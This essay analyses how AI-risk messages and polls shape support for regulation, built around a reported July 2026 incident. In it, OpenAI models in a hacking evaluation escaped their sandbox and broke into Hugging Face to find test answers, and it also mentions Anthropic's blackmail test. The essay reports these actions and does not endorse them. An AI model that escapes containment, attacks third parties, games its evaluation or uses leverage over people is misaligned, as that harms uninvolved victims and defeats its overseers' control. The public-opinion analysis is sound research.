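The company in Anthropic's blackmail test was fictional, so nobody was harmed. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Campaigners could now describe a real incident, and a firm that was already testing messages about AI risk rewrote its script to include the breach.

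### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was meant to have no internet access. The models escaped around 9 July and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, looking for the answers to the test. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien, 2026) describes this as the first publicly verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish on their own.

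Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. The announcement was titled "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". OpenAI published a fuller account on 26 August, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent report the same day.

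In its August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot" and admits several failures. One OpenAI team had noticed related behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a security problem in early July did not understand its significance. OpenAI had also not applied its usual monitoring to the test. It estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems.

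The victim was real, but the models were in an unusual situation. OpenAI had given them hacking tasks, some of which may have had no solution, and had reduced their safeguards to see what they could do. When it later repeated such tests with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally runs on, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, with the largest drop more than 100-fold. A single incident also can't show how often models behave this way, whereas Anthropic could at least calculate a rate for its artificial blackmail scenario by repeating it.

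### A warning, a security failure or a publicity stunt

Journalists and the experts they quoted disagreed about what kind of event this was. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, presented it as the sort of accident safety researchers had long predicted. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, told them that nobody had intended the attack, no human took part in it, and it was clear evidence that society does not know how to build more powerful agents safely.

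Others saw a security failure. In the same article, the cybersecurity researcher Jake Williams suspected "a control failure" in OpenAI's testing lab and asked why any business would trust the company with sensitive data again. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, quoted in Common Dreams, objected to the terms "rogue" and "loss of human control". She argued that people who use them confuse autonomy with a badly designed reward on a task OpenAI had directed the models to do.

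A third group suspected marketing. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security expert Marcus Hutchins, who called OpenAI's statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Box's chief information security officer, Heather Ceylan, thought the breach made both companies look suspiciously good. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, said that talk of a model "going rogue" shifts blame from the company to the model, and that journalists on deadline tend to repeat it.

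Casey Newton called the marketing theory ridiculous in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, because OpenAI had lost control of its models, harmed a partner and failed to notice for days. He discloses in the same piece that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The dates support his view, since Hugging Face made the attack public five days before OpenAI spoke, so OpenAI did not choose whether people would hear about it. By 7 August, Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, was describing the breach as a problem costing the company millions. A weaker version of the theory is still plausible, because a company can describe a real failure in flattering terms, as the July announcement, with "partner" in its title, does to some extent.

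The August account partly supports each of the other two groups. The missing monitoring and the overlooked signs in May are consistent with a security failure. But some agents wrote in their reasoning (not always a reliable guide to behaviour) that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, and some did not join in. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models were only doing their assigned task. A company can fail to supervise a system that also does things nobody asked for, and Newton makes much the same point.

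Which account people hear still matters, because each suggests a different remedy. People who hear about a security failure may want OpenAI to pay damages and fix its systems. Those who hear a warning about AI in general may want the government to test every developer's models, and those who hear about a stunt may want no action.

Straight Arrow concludes that the national media mostly adopted OpenAI's framing, though it cites only two headlines. One, from ABC7, begins "OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own", which attributes the claim to the company but omits that the models were taking a hacking test. Five weeks after Khlaaf objected to the word "rogue", it still appeared in the headline of Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

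### Two rounds of focus groups

Engagious tests messages for companies and campaigners. In July and August 2026 it ran two rounds of dial tests on AI risk, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

In a dial test, people listen to a message and continuously adjust a dial or on-screen control to show how they are responding. Software averages the ratings moment by moment, so the researchers can see which sentence raised or lowered them. In a discussion afterward, the researchers try to find out why. Engagious has run its dial tests online since 2020, so it can put people from different regions in the same group.

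Averages can hide disagreement. In this invented example, five people rate two sentences from 0 to 100:

| Sentence | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70, 60, 50, 40, 30 | 50 |
| B | 90, 90, 50, 10, 10 | 50 |

Sentences A and B both score 50, but only B divides the audience. Separating conservatives' ratings from liberals' reveals such a split if it follows political lines. A low rating can also be ambiguous, since a listener might turn the dial down because a claim is unconvincing or because it is convincing but unpleasant.

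In Round 1, on 28 and 29 July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Engagious reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For Round 2, on 13 and 20 August, a simple account of the Hugging Face breach and why it was worrying replaced the executives' warnings. Most participants had not heard of the breach, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that catastrophic risks no longer sounded like fearmongering afterwards.

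From these sessions the firm recommends a message in four stages:

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Current problems | Jobs, children, privacy, data centres and the feeling that AI is dehumanising |
| Emerging problems | The Hugging Face breach |
| Future problems | People who use AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and AI that threatens humanity by itself |
| Government action | Six specific rules |

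The six rules are safety testing by the Department of Energy, compulsory reporting of incidents, an emergency off switch, tighter export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass their own laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres. Engagious thought from the start that familiar problems should come first, and the forced-choice test of 18 messages also suggests this. It did not foresee that it would need a real incident for people to take the third stage seriously.

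Participants in Round 1 supported all six rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives who rejected the executives' warnings still wanted an off switch. Based on Engagious' evidence, a campaign for only these rules may not need to persuade anyone that AI could end humanity. The breach might still make people care more about the rules or accept stricter ones, but Engagious does not report either effect.

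Supporters also had reservations. Conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them competently. Some conservative men feared that domestic rules would leave China unconstrained, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement.

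### What the change between rounds can show

Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random, and it changed several things at once, so the results do not establish that real incidents persuade people while warnings from authorities fail to.

| Change in Round 2 | Why it might have made catastrophe more plausible |
|---|---|
| The breach came in | It is a real example |
| The executives went out | Conservatives may have distrusted them |
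| "AI is dehumanizing" replaced "AI is making people dumber" | A better opening may win trust for what follows |
| The script admitted that the danger sounds like Hollywood | This answers an objection before anyone raises it |
| The sessions took place two to three weeks later | The people and the news may have differed |

The first two changes are particularly hard to separate. Suppose conservatives rate the plausibility of catastrophe at 4.5 out of 10 when they hear no argument for it, 4.0 when they hear the executives and 6.0 when they hear about the breach. These figures are invented. Then

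difference between rounds = 6.0 − 4.0 = 2.0

effect of the breach = 6.0 − 4.5 = 1.5

The other half-point comes from dropping messengers who put people off. An experiment would need four randomly assigned groups, which would hear the executives' warnings, an account of the breach, both or neither. The group that hears both would also show whether a real incident makes the warnings more believable.

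Musk, Altman and Amodei are an odd test of authority because they sell the product they warn about. Kahn and Forlini note that many people take such warnings as marketing, and that David Sacks, a former Trump adviser, accused Anthropic of "fearmongering" to obtain rules that suit it. Warnings from independent scientists might be more persuasive. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans most trust independent experts, outside both government and the industry, to regulate AI. That trust may not extend to the experts' predictions, and Engagious did not test a warning from an independent expert.

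Even with a real breach, the argument still relies on authority. Participants had no way to check the story, and much of what anyone knows about it comes from OpenAI, the company Altman runs, although Hugging Face also confirmed the attack. One possible reason participants believed it is that a company gains little by admitting that its models attacked a partner. If that is the reason, an admission of failure could persuade people where a prediction from the same company would not.

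Engagious writes that the "full extent" of the breach came to light between the rounds. The timing is less tidy than that:

| Date in 2026 | Breach | Focus groups |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | |
| 28 and 29 July | OpenAI publishes further details on both days | Round 1 |
| 13 August | | Round 2, first date |
| 18 August | News of OpenAI's training pause | |
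| 20 August | | Round 2, second date |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full account | |

The essential facts were public a week before Round 1, and the full account appeared six days after the last session. Forlini (2026), *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, was available to participants on 20 August but not to those on 13 August. This probably made little difference, since most participants had not heard of the breach, though other news about AI could have affected them. The dates also suggest that the breach and its news coverage did not persuade many people on their own, since Engagious had to tell most participants about it.

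The groups were probably small, as focus groups are, though Engagious publishes neither their size nor the dial scores. Imagine 20 conservatives in each round, with 8 persuaded in the first and 14 in the second, a rise from 40% to 70%. The margin of error for the difference would be

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 20 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 20) ≈ 0.29

or 29 percentage points, so even a rise of 30 points would barely exceed it. The formula also assumes that people answer independently, which is doubtful in a group discussion.

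In *We solve messaging challenges*, Engagious offers to "develop winning messages", so it has good reason to rewrite a weak script until it works, but less reason to find out which change made the difference. It did test an opposing script that made many promises about health, food and economic growth, and participants found many of the claims hard to believe. Companies with more at stake might write a better one. Engagious does not report testing the obvious replies that the breach was ordinary carelessness or a stunt. Framing effects tend to be small when people hear competing frames, so the result might not hold in a real debate.

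Even if the breach did persuade people, it supports some parts of the third stage better than others. It is direct evidence that AI systems can attack a target nobody chose for them, and indirect evidence that criminals could use similar systems to do damage. It provides almost no evidence about whether a small group could use AI to gain control over everyone else, and it doesn't show that AI could cause extinction, which would require far more than breaking into a company.

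Participants compared the breach with fiction, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious suggests that its own references to Hollywood may have prompted these comparisons. Nobody knows whether these stories helped people understand the breach or gave them an exaggerated idea of it. To find out, researchers could ask participants afterwards what the models had been told to do and what damage they had done.

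### Polls before and after July 2026

If the breach changed national opinion, polls that asked the same question before and after it should show a difference. Most available comparisons do not isolate the breach's effect.

| Pollster and answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research: want more regulation of AI | 60%, December 2025 | 66%, October 2026 |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 31%, 2025 | 39%, 2026 |
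| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 50%, June 2025 | 52%, June 2026 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: workers worried that AI may make their job obsolete | 21%, April 2025 | 30%, March 2026 |

Only the Navigator comparison clearly runs from before the breach to after it. However, it covers ten months, and a steady rise of 0.6 points a month would produce the same six-point increase without any breach.

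The other comparisons indicate how much opinion was changing anyway. The figures from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) rose well before July, while those from Pew Research Center (2026) hardly moved. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) compares one year with the next, so its eight-point rise cannot be tied to a particular month. The rise was 11 points among adults under 30, who also became much more likely to expect job losses, so concern about jobs is at least one other possible explanation.

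The best baseline comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026). Its survey of 1,320 Americans ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's disclosure. It found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, the same as in the spring. Opposition to a data centre near the respondent's home had risen by 12 points in the four months between surveys, so at least one view about AI was already changing quickly before the disclosure. Repeating both questions would provide a much better comparison than the Navigator figures, though the results would also reflect everything else that happened after July.

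Comparing results from different pollsters can give the wrong answer. YouGov (2026) found in May that 71% of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast. An AP-NORC poll in October put the figure at 64%, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026). The seven-point drop after the breach more likely reflects differences in question wording and in how the two pollsters recruit people than a fall in concern.

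Polls in September, two months after models attacked a company without being told to, found a lot of worry about this kind of danger. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac University found that 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, but the computer scientist who commented on its results said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

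Making catastrophe plausible may also do little to make it a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 25% both thought so and left AI out of their top two issues. That means

share of believers who left AI out = 0.25 / 0.27 ≈ 93%

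The title goes too far, because someone whose two main issues are prices and health care may still care about extinction. But these voters already accepted what Engagious' second script was meant to establish, and few of them put AI near the top of their priorities. The poll predates the breach, so it cannot show whether a real example affects priorities more than an existing belief does.

### Hopes for a "Three Mile Island for AI"

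According to Kahn and Forlini, some AI security experts had thought that only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would create enough public pressure for regulation, referring to the 1979 accident at a Pennsylvania nuclear power plant. The comparison holds only if an accident changes public opinion and the change lasts until politicians act. The article offers no evidence for either.

The two events also differ in ways that matter for opinion. Thousands of people left their homes after the nuclear accident, whereas the breach affected a company that most of the public had never heard of. The accident happened 12 days after the release of *The China Syndrome*, a film about safety failures at a nuclear plant. To measure the accident's effect on opinion, researchers have to separate it from the film's effect, much as Engagious would have to separate the effect of the breach from that of its references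 to Hollywood.

The change in opinion that pollsters measure after an accident depends on when they ask. Support for strict rules might rise from 60% to 68% in the first month, for example, but be back at 62% a year later. Engagious measured reactions within a single session, so its result doesn't show how much opinion would have changed after a month or a year.

A brief change might be enough if politicians act quickly, and they may respond to an incident without waiting for the public. Connor Leahy of ControlAI told Kahn and Forlini that people he had spoken to in Washington were "already freaking out quite a bit", though he campaigns for regulation and so has a motive to say this. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress introduced a bill requiring developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down. They had probably begun drafting it earlier.

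Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, doubted that the breach alone would lead to regulation. He thought it would add to the alarm American officials had felt in April, when Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find weaknesses in much of the world's software. If incidents affect opinion cumulatively, polls taken before and after a single incident will tend to miss their effect.

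## What changes support for regulation

The main weakness of polls taken before and after an incident is that they also pick up the effects of other news. Survey experiments avoid this problem. Three large experiments that asked what people want governments to do suggest that warnings about AI raise support for regulation a little, while promises of its benefits reduce that support less or not at all.

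### Warnings and promises

Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen published one of these experiments in the journal *Science Communication* in 2025. In May 2024 they gave Americans a mock news article of just over 400 words. The favourable version described better medical diagnosis, more efficient work, safer streets and personalised teaching. The unfavourable version covered the same subjects but warned of serious errors, surveillance and students who never learn to write. The final analysis included 829 people who had read the favourable article, 877 who had read the unfavourable one, and 1,330 who had read only a short definition of AI.

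The table compares each article's readers with the people who read only the definition, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Question | Favourable article | Unfavourable article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for jobs, health care, education and so on | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant effect | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No significant effect | +0.31 |

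The warning shifted views on regulation by only 3.5% of the scale's range, about a third as much as it shifted support for developing AI. The favourable article made AI more popular without making regulation seem less important, so people evidently do not treat supporting AI and regulating it as opposites. Because each article made several arguments, the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

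Palm and colleagues removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group read no article, so this rule could not exclude anyone from it, and the groups may therefore have differed in more than what they read. This probably does not explain the whole result for regulation, because the same rule applied to the favourable article, which had no significant effect.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested a narrower subject on 2,142 Americans recruited through Prolific. Some participants read a favourable text about how AI could cut energy use in buildings. Others read an unfavourable text warning that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. A control group read neither. Crediting the claims to a scientist rather than the news made almost no difference. Participants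 answered on a scale from −100 to 100.

| Question | Control average | Favourable text | Unfavourable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental rules | 41.7 | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Government should subsidise AI-enabled heating and cooling | 6.7 | +15.4 | −6.3 |

Brodeur and colleagues write in their summary that the favourable text lowered support for regulation, but that result was not statistically significant. They used one-sided tests, looking for an effect only in the predicted direction, which halves the p value. The one-sided p value is 0.069 for the favourable text and 0.027 for the unfavourable text, and the two-sided values are 0.138 and 0.053. By the usual two-sided standard, neither text clearly changed support for regulation compared with reading nothing.

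Support for regulation differed by almost 10 points between the two groups of readers (p < 0.001). The choice of frame therefore affected support, but it is uncertain how much of the gap came from the promise and how much from the warning.

Support for regulation also changed only about a fifth as much as beliefs about the environment did. The favourable text had a much larger effect on support for subsidies. Brodeur and colleagues point out that the text and the subsidy both concerned energy use in buildings, which may explain the larger effect. A campaigner who wants a particular rule may therefore do better to describe the problem it would solve than to make people more negative about AI in general.

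### Statements from invented politicians

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) report the largest of the three experiments in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. It covered 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Only 24% of the control group knew that chatbots such as ChatGPT work by prediction, and 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

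Everyone outside the control group then read one of three statements by a fictitious politician. The optimistic statement predicted new jobs and promised to promote automation and AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined both positions. Because these were political appeals, the experiment does not show what effect neutral information about automation would have.

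In the control group, 64% said politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The next table shows how each statement changed that share, in percentage points.

| Statement | United States | Germany | Italy | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −5.7 | −2.4 | +0.4 | −2.6 |
| Balanced | +2.8 | +0.3 | +8.5 | +4.0 |
| Pessimistic | +6.3 | +2.7 | +10.8 | +6.7 |

All three combined effects are statistically significant, but none of the effects in Germany is. Battiston and colleagues describe the findings as similar across countries, a description that fits the pessimistic statement better than the optimistic one.

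"Intervene" is also vague. Someone who wants subsidies for AI companies and someone who wants to break those companies up could both answer yes. When people chose from a list of specific policies, all three statements slightly raised support for constraints on big technology companies, the outcome closest to regulation, by similar amounts. However, the pessimistic statement produced more support than the optimistic one for taxing firms that use robots.

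The statements mostly affected people who started with the opposite view. The optimistic statement reduced pessimists' demand for intervention, and the pessimistic one mainly made optimists more likely to mention job losses. A warning about AI may therefore persuade some optimists, at least briefly.

Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences in policy views. If these people were spread evenly over the four groups, with about 750 in each, the margin of error for comparing two groups would be

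1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35 / 750) ≈ 0.05

or five percentage points. The original effect of the pessimistic statement, 6.7 points, would probably have shown up, but a remainder of two or three points could have gone unnoticed. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government also came between the two surveys, and may have drowned out a three-paragraph statement about AI.

### How the question changes the answer

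The wording of a survey question can frame AI as much as an article does. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely American voters that asked about federal oversight in eight ways, with support ranging from 59% to 78%. The institute advocates regulation but describes its research as independent.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) includes the full questions. The 78% comes from a choice between "no regulation", which placed "all responsibility for illegal activity" on users, and "regulatory guardrails", which mentioned preventing AI "from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control". 8% chose no regulation.

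The 59% comes from a question about government testing of advanced models before release. The question included the criticism that testing "could give the government too much influence over private technology companies". The institute writes that its central questions presented regulation along with the counterargument, but the question behind the 78% mentions no drawback of guardrails.

These two questions also concern different policies and offer different kinds of answers, so wording alone does not explain the 19-point gap. The poll has better comparisons, in which the proposed ban stays the same or nearly the same and only the alternative changes.

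| Proposed ban | Alternative | Chose the ban |
|---|---|---|
| AI more powerful than today's, until research proves it safe | No regulation | 63% |
| AI more powerful than today's, until research proves it safe | Guardrails | 21% |
| Local data centres | Data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% |
| Local data centres | Data centres with AI guardrails | 38% |

In this poll, 63% of voters chose a ban on more powerful AI when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% did when guardrails were offered. These answers are consistent for anyone who prefers guardrails to a ban and a ban to no regulation. A campaigner could quote the first figure and a company the second, but either would mislead readers who weren't told what the alternative was.

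Another question asked people to agree or disagree that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems and that Congress should address it. Because this combines two claims, someone who doubts the risk but wants Congress to investigate has no accurate answer. The question also includes no opposing argument. The 84% who agreed may therefore include people with quite different views.

A poll's margin of error does not cover such problems. Fox News (2026) acknowledges in the notes to its May poll that "question wording and order can influence results". The AI Policy Institute once had YouGov repeat some of its questions with the same wording and got similar answers. This checked whether the results depended on the institute's respondents, but it could not show whether they depended on the wording.

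Support for regulation can stay high even when a survey question mentions a drawback. Gallup asked Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly. About 80% favoured keeping the rules, 9% preferred faster development and 11% were unsure. But "rules for AI safety" could cover many different policies, and Gallup did not ask which ones people wanted.

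### Choosing between whole policies

One way to make people weigh several features of a policy is a conjoint experiment, in which they choose between complete packages. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg report such an experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. This is one of the pairs they offered:

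| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Level | National | International |

Someone who wants both safety and international rules has to give up one of them here. Lundgren and Tallberg varied the three features at random, and each person judged nine pairs about AI at work, in policing and in war. They averaged over all the pairs to work out how much each feature affected people's choices.

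People chose proposals that aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals that aimed at innovation. That is about four times the effect of either other feature. But the 12 points understate how often safety won a direct contest, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim. In the other 57%,

gap between safety and innovation ≈ 12 / 0.57 ≈ 21 points

or roughly 60% for safety and 40% for innovation. This is a clear preference, but much less lopsided than the 78% to 8% in the AI Policy Institute's poll. In the conjoint experiment, the loser was a proposal to regulate AI in a way that helps innovation, which many supporters of regulation could accept. People gave even the less popular features average ratings above the midpoint of the scale.

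The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. It was not statistically significant in China (p = 0.072) or, according to the paper's supplement, in India once the researchers weighted the answers to match the population. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones.

Everyone read a balanced description of AI's benefits and risks before choosing, so the preference for safety held even after a reminder of what AI could offer. The preference was stronger among people who saw AI as risky. However, Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary how risky AI seemed, so their study can't show whether a frightening message would increase the preference. People who dislike new technology may both see more risk and want more safety.

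### How much room is left

Most Americans already wanted more regulation before the summer of 2026. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 65% of 1,330 adults said in February and March that the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share was 53% among Republicans and 43% among people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very positive.

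Specific rules can be even more popular. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, found that 89% wanted to require companies to publish their safety test results, and the same share wanted independent reviews of the most powerful systems. Participants in Engagious' first round of focus groups also backed specific rules without hearing about the Hugging Face breach.

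When nearly everyone supports a rule, even a persuasive message can raise support only slightly. If 90% of people already support a rule, for example, a warning that persuades one in ten of the rest raises support by one percentage point.

rise from 50% support = 0.1 × 50 = 5 points

rise from 89% support = 0.1 × 11 = 1.1 points

An experiment would need about 1,600 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the first rise, and about 12,000 per group for the same chance of detecting the second. Researchers who test a warning on a very popular rule could therefore find no effect, even if the warning is just as persuasive as it would be for a less popular rule. A yes-or-no question also misses people who move from mild to strong support.

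High support cannot be the only reason that messages have small effects. Optimistic messages have plenty of room to lower support, yet Battiston and colleagues' optimistic statement had less effect than the pessimistic one. General concern about AI has also been stable since mid-2023, although it had far more room to rise than support for regulation did. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

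Opinion seems to change more on concrete questions. Between the spring and summer surveys in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposition to local data centres rose sharply, while the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI did not change significantly. This may be because people can picture a data centre near their homes but have to imagine for themselves what more regulation would involve, though the surveys do not show whether this is the reason.

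### Support without priority

Regulation can have broad support without deciding many people's votes. In the poll that Jain reports, only 6% of registered voters put AI among their two most important issues. The following week, 74% of likely voters told the AI Policy Institute that AI would become a more important political issue, but people can predict that without caring more about AI themselves.

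A respondent can support a dozen policies in a survey without giving up anything, whereas a voter has to choose a candidate who comes with positions on all of them. Take 100 voters, of whom 80 support a rule and 6 put AI among their top two issues. If support is equally common among those 6, then

voters who support the rule and prioritise AI = 0.8 × 6 ≈ 5

Perhaps half of those five would already have been voting against a candidate who opposes the rule, so the candidate would be risking two or three votes rather than 80. That could decide a close race, but a candidate would probably lose more votes by opposing something popular on prices or health care. AI ranked low in the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey for a similar reason, since respondents had to compare it with problems such as war and unemployment.

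Some voters may also see little difference between the parties on AI regulation, though most people's answers follow their party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. AI regulation had the highest share of "about the same" answers, at 24%, but 73% of Democrats and only 8% of Republicans thought Harris would have done better.

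Battiston and colleagues found that party leaders in the United States, Germany and Italy rarely mentioned AI in their Facebook posts or election programmes. They suggest that parties gain little from an extreme position because the public is fairly moderate on AI and nobody knows who will win or lose from it in the long run. This is an inference, because their experiment studied voters, not politicians. It is also possible that voters give AI a low priority because politicians seldom talk about it.

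A message can raise support for a policy while making people less willing to act. Battiston and colleagues offered participants three real Change.org petitions, which mirrored the optimistic, balanced and pessimistic statements. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign one. The balanced statement increased demand for intervention but lowered the share willing to sign any petition by 3.5 points. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 3 points, and the pessimistic one had no significant effect on it.

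The researchers conclude that turning AI into a political issue reduces mobilisation. The details are less discouraging for campaigners who want regulation, because almost all of the fall after the balanced statement came from the petition to promote AI, which lost 3.4 points. However, the optimistic statement lowered willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 2.3 points. Willingness was also a poor guide to action, since only about 3% of all participants went on to sign.

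None of these experiments measured how much a candidate's position on AI affects votes. A conjoint experiment could measure this by asking people to choose between pairs of candidates whose positions on AI, prices, health care and immigration vary at random. If some participants first read a warning about AI, researchers could also test whether the warning made AI matter more in their choice or only made them more likely to tell a pollster that they support regulation.

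## What honest communication asks of researchers and laboratories

Campaigners who want voters to care more about AI have good reason to choose the most persuasive message, but a message can persuade people by misleading them even if every statement in it is true.

### Informing and mobilising

Informing an audience means making its beliefs more accurate, which is a different goal from mobilising people to sign, call or vote. A campaigner who counts only signatures will not notice when a message mobilises people but fails to inform them.

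Trippenbach and colleagues, who ran the forced-choice test of 18 messages, are openly interested in mobilising people. They argue that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic), and so think deaths like Adam Raine's are more common than they may be. They conclude that vivid stories of present harm can raise AI's political profile "regardless of how common they may be". Raine's death was real, so a campaigner can describe it without saying anything false, but would know in advance that many listeners may overestimate how often such deaths happen.

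A fact-checker can catch a false statement by comparing it with the evidence, but catching a true statement that misleads requires asking readers what they concluded from it. For example, researchers could show one group the headline "AI blackmails engineer in 84% of test runs", give a second group Anthropic's full account of the test, and show a third group nothing. They could then ask all three groups whether the model usually chooses blackmail when it has milder options, which it does not.

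| Group | Wrongly answers yes |
|---|---|
| Headline | 60% |
| Full account | 15% |
| Nothing | 25% |

false belief added by the headline = 60 − 25 = 35 points

The 84% is correct, yet most of the headline's readers end up with a false belief that few readers of the full account share.

### Five tests for a message

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars about the stories people tell about AI. They recommend asking who is telling a story, in what genre and for what purpose, and who stands to gain from it. These questions can reveal a motive, but people with a motive often tell the truth, so readers can also test the message itself.

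| Test | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Would the audience's belief survive the full report? | A headline about blackmail that omits the model's lack of other options |
| Is the example typical, or the most extreme one available? | A staged test presented as everyday behaviour |
| Does a ranking state its measure? | "The most dangerous AI crimes", with no explanation of the scoring |
| Does the message give the odds and the disagreement? | "AI will kill us all", with no sign that many experts doubt it |
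| Does the speaker disclose an interest? | A warning about a product from a company that sells it, with no mention of the sales |

These tests are rules of thumb, not an established scale, and some need qualifying. An extreme example is honest if the speaker labels it as extreme. A single case shows that something can happen, and it misleads only when people take it as a guide to how often that thing happens.

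A single probability can also hide a dispute. Price recalls that before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Averaging the two gives

(0.00001 + 0.01) / 2 ≈ 0.005

or about 1 in 200, which describes neither group's view and conceals that they differed by a factor of 1,000. An honest account would give both figures and say who held which.

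Disclosing an interest usually takes little space. The Philadelphia Inquirer's article on AI safety campaigners disclosed The Washington Post's content partnership with OpenAI in one sentence. But a claim is not false just because the person making it has an interest. Price warns that people with something to lose often attack the motives of those who bring bad news, and he would ignore such attacks unless they bear on the credibility of the person being attacked.

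Hardly any title can pass all five tests by itself, so it seems fair to apply them to whatever most of the audience will see. For an online video, that is the title, the thumbnail and the opening sentences.

### Three strategies and their candour

People who warn about AI disagree about which danger to mention first. The Seismic Foundation would lead with jobs and children, because those are what move people. Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic, would state the gravest fear outright, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do in the title of their book. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender would keep to harms that AI has demonstrably caused.

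Seismic's approach raises an awkward question about candour because it would give the public a different reason to act from the one that persuaded Trippenbach and colleagues. In a footnote addressed to other members of the AI safety community, they write that "we were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". They think this community is unusual and that much of the population may be incapable of engaging with such warnings.

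Whether that is candid depends largely on what the speaker asks for. A campaigner who fears extinction might tell a meeting of parents that compulsory safety tests would protect children from harmful chatbots. If the tests would do that, the parents get what the campaigner promised, and the campaigner's other reason does them no harm. But if the campaigner used the same argument to ask for a halt to all more powerful AI, the parents would be supporting the halt without hearing the main argument for it, since protecting children from today's chatbots does not require one. Some would probably feel deceived if they found out.

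A campaigner can avoid this by starting with jobs and saying in the same talk that extinction is the greater worry. Engagious' four-stage script already moves from familiar problems to catastrophe, though a speaker would still have to say which matters most to them. Seismic has published its strategy, but few people who sign a petition will read the paper behind it.

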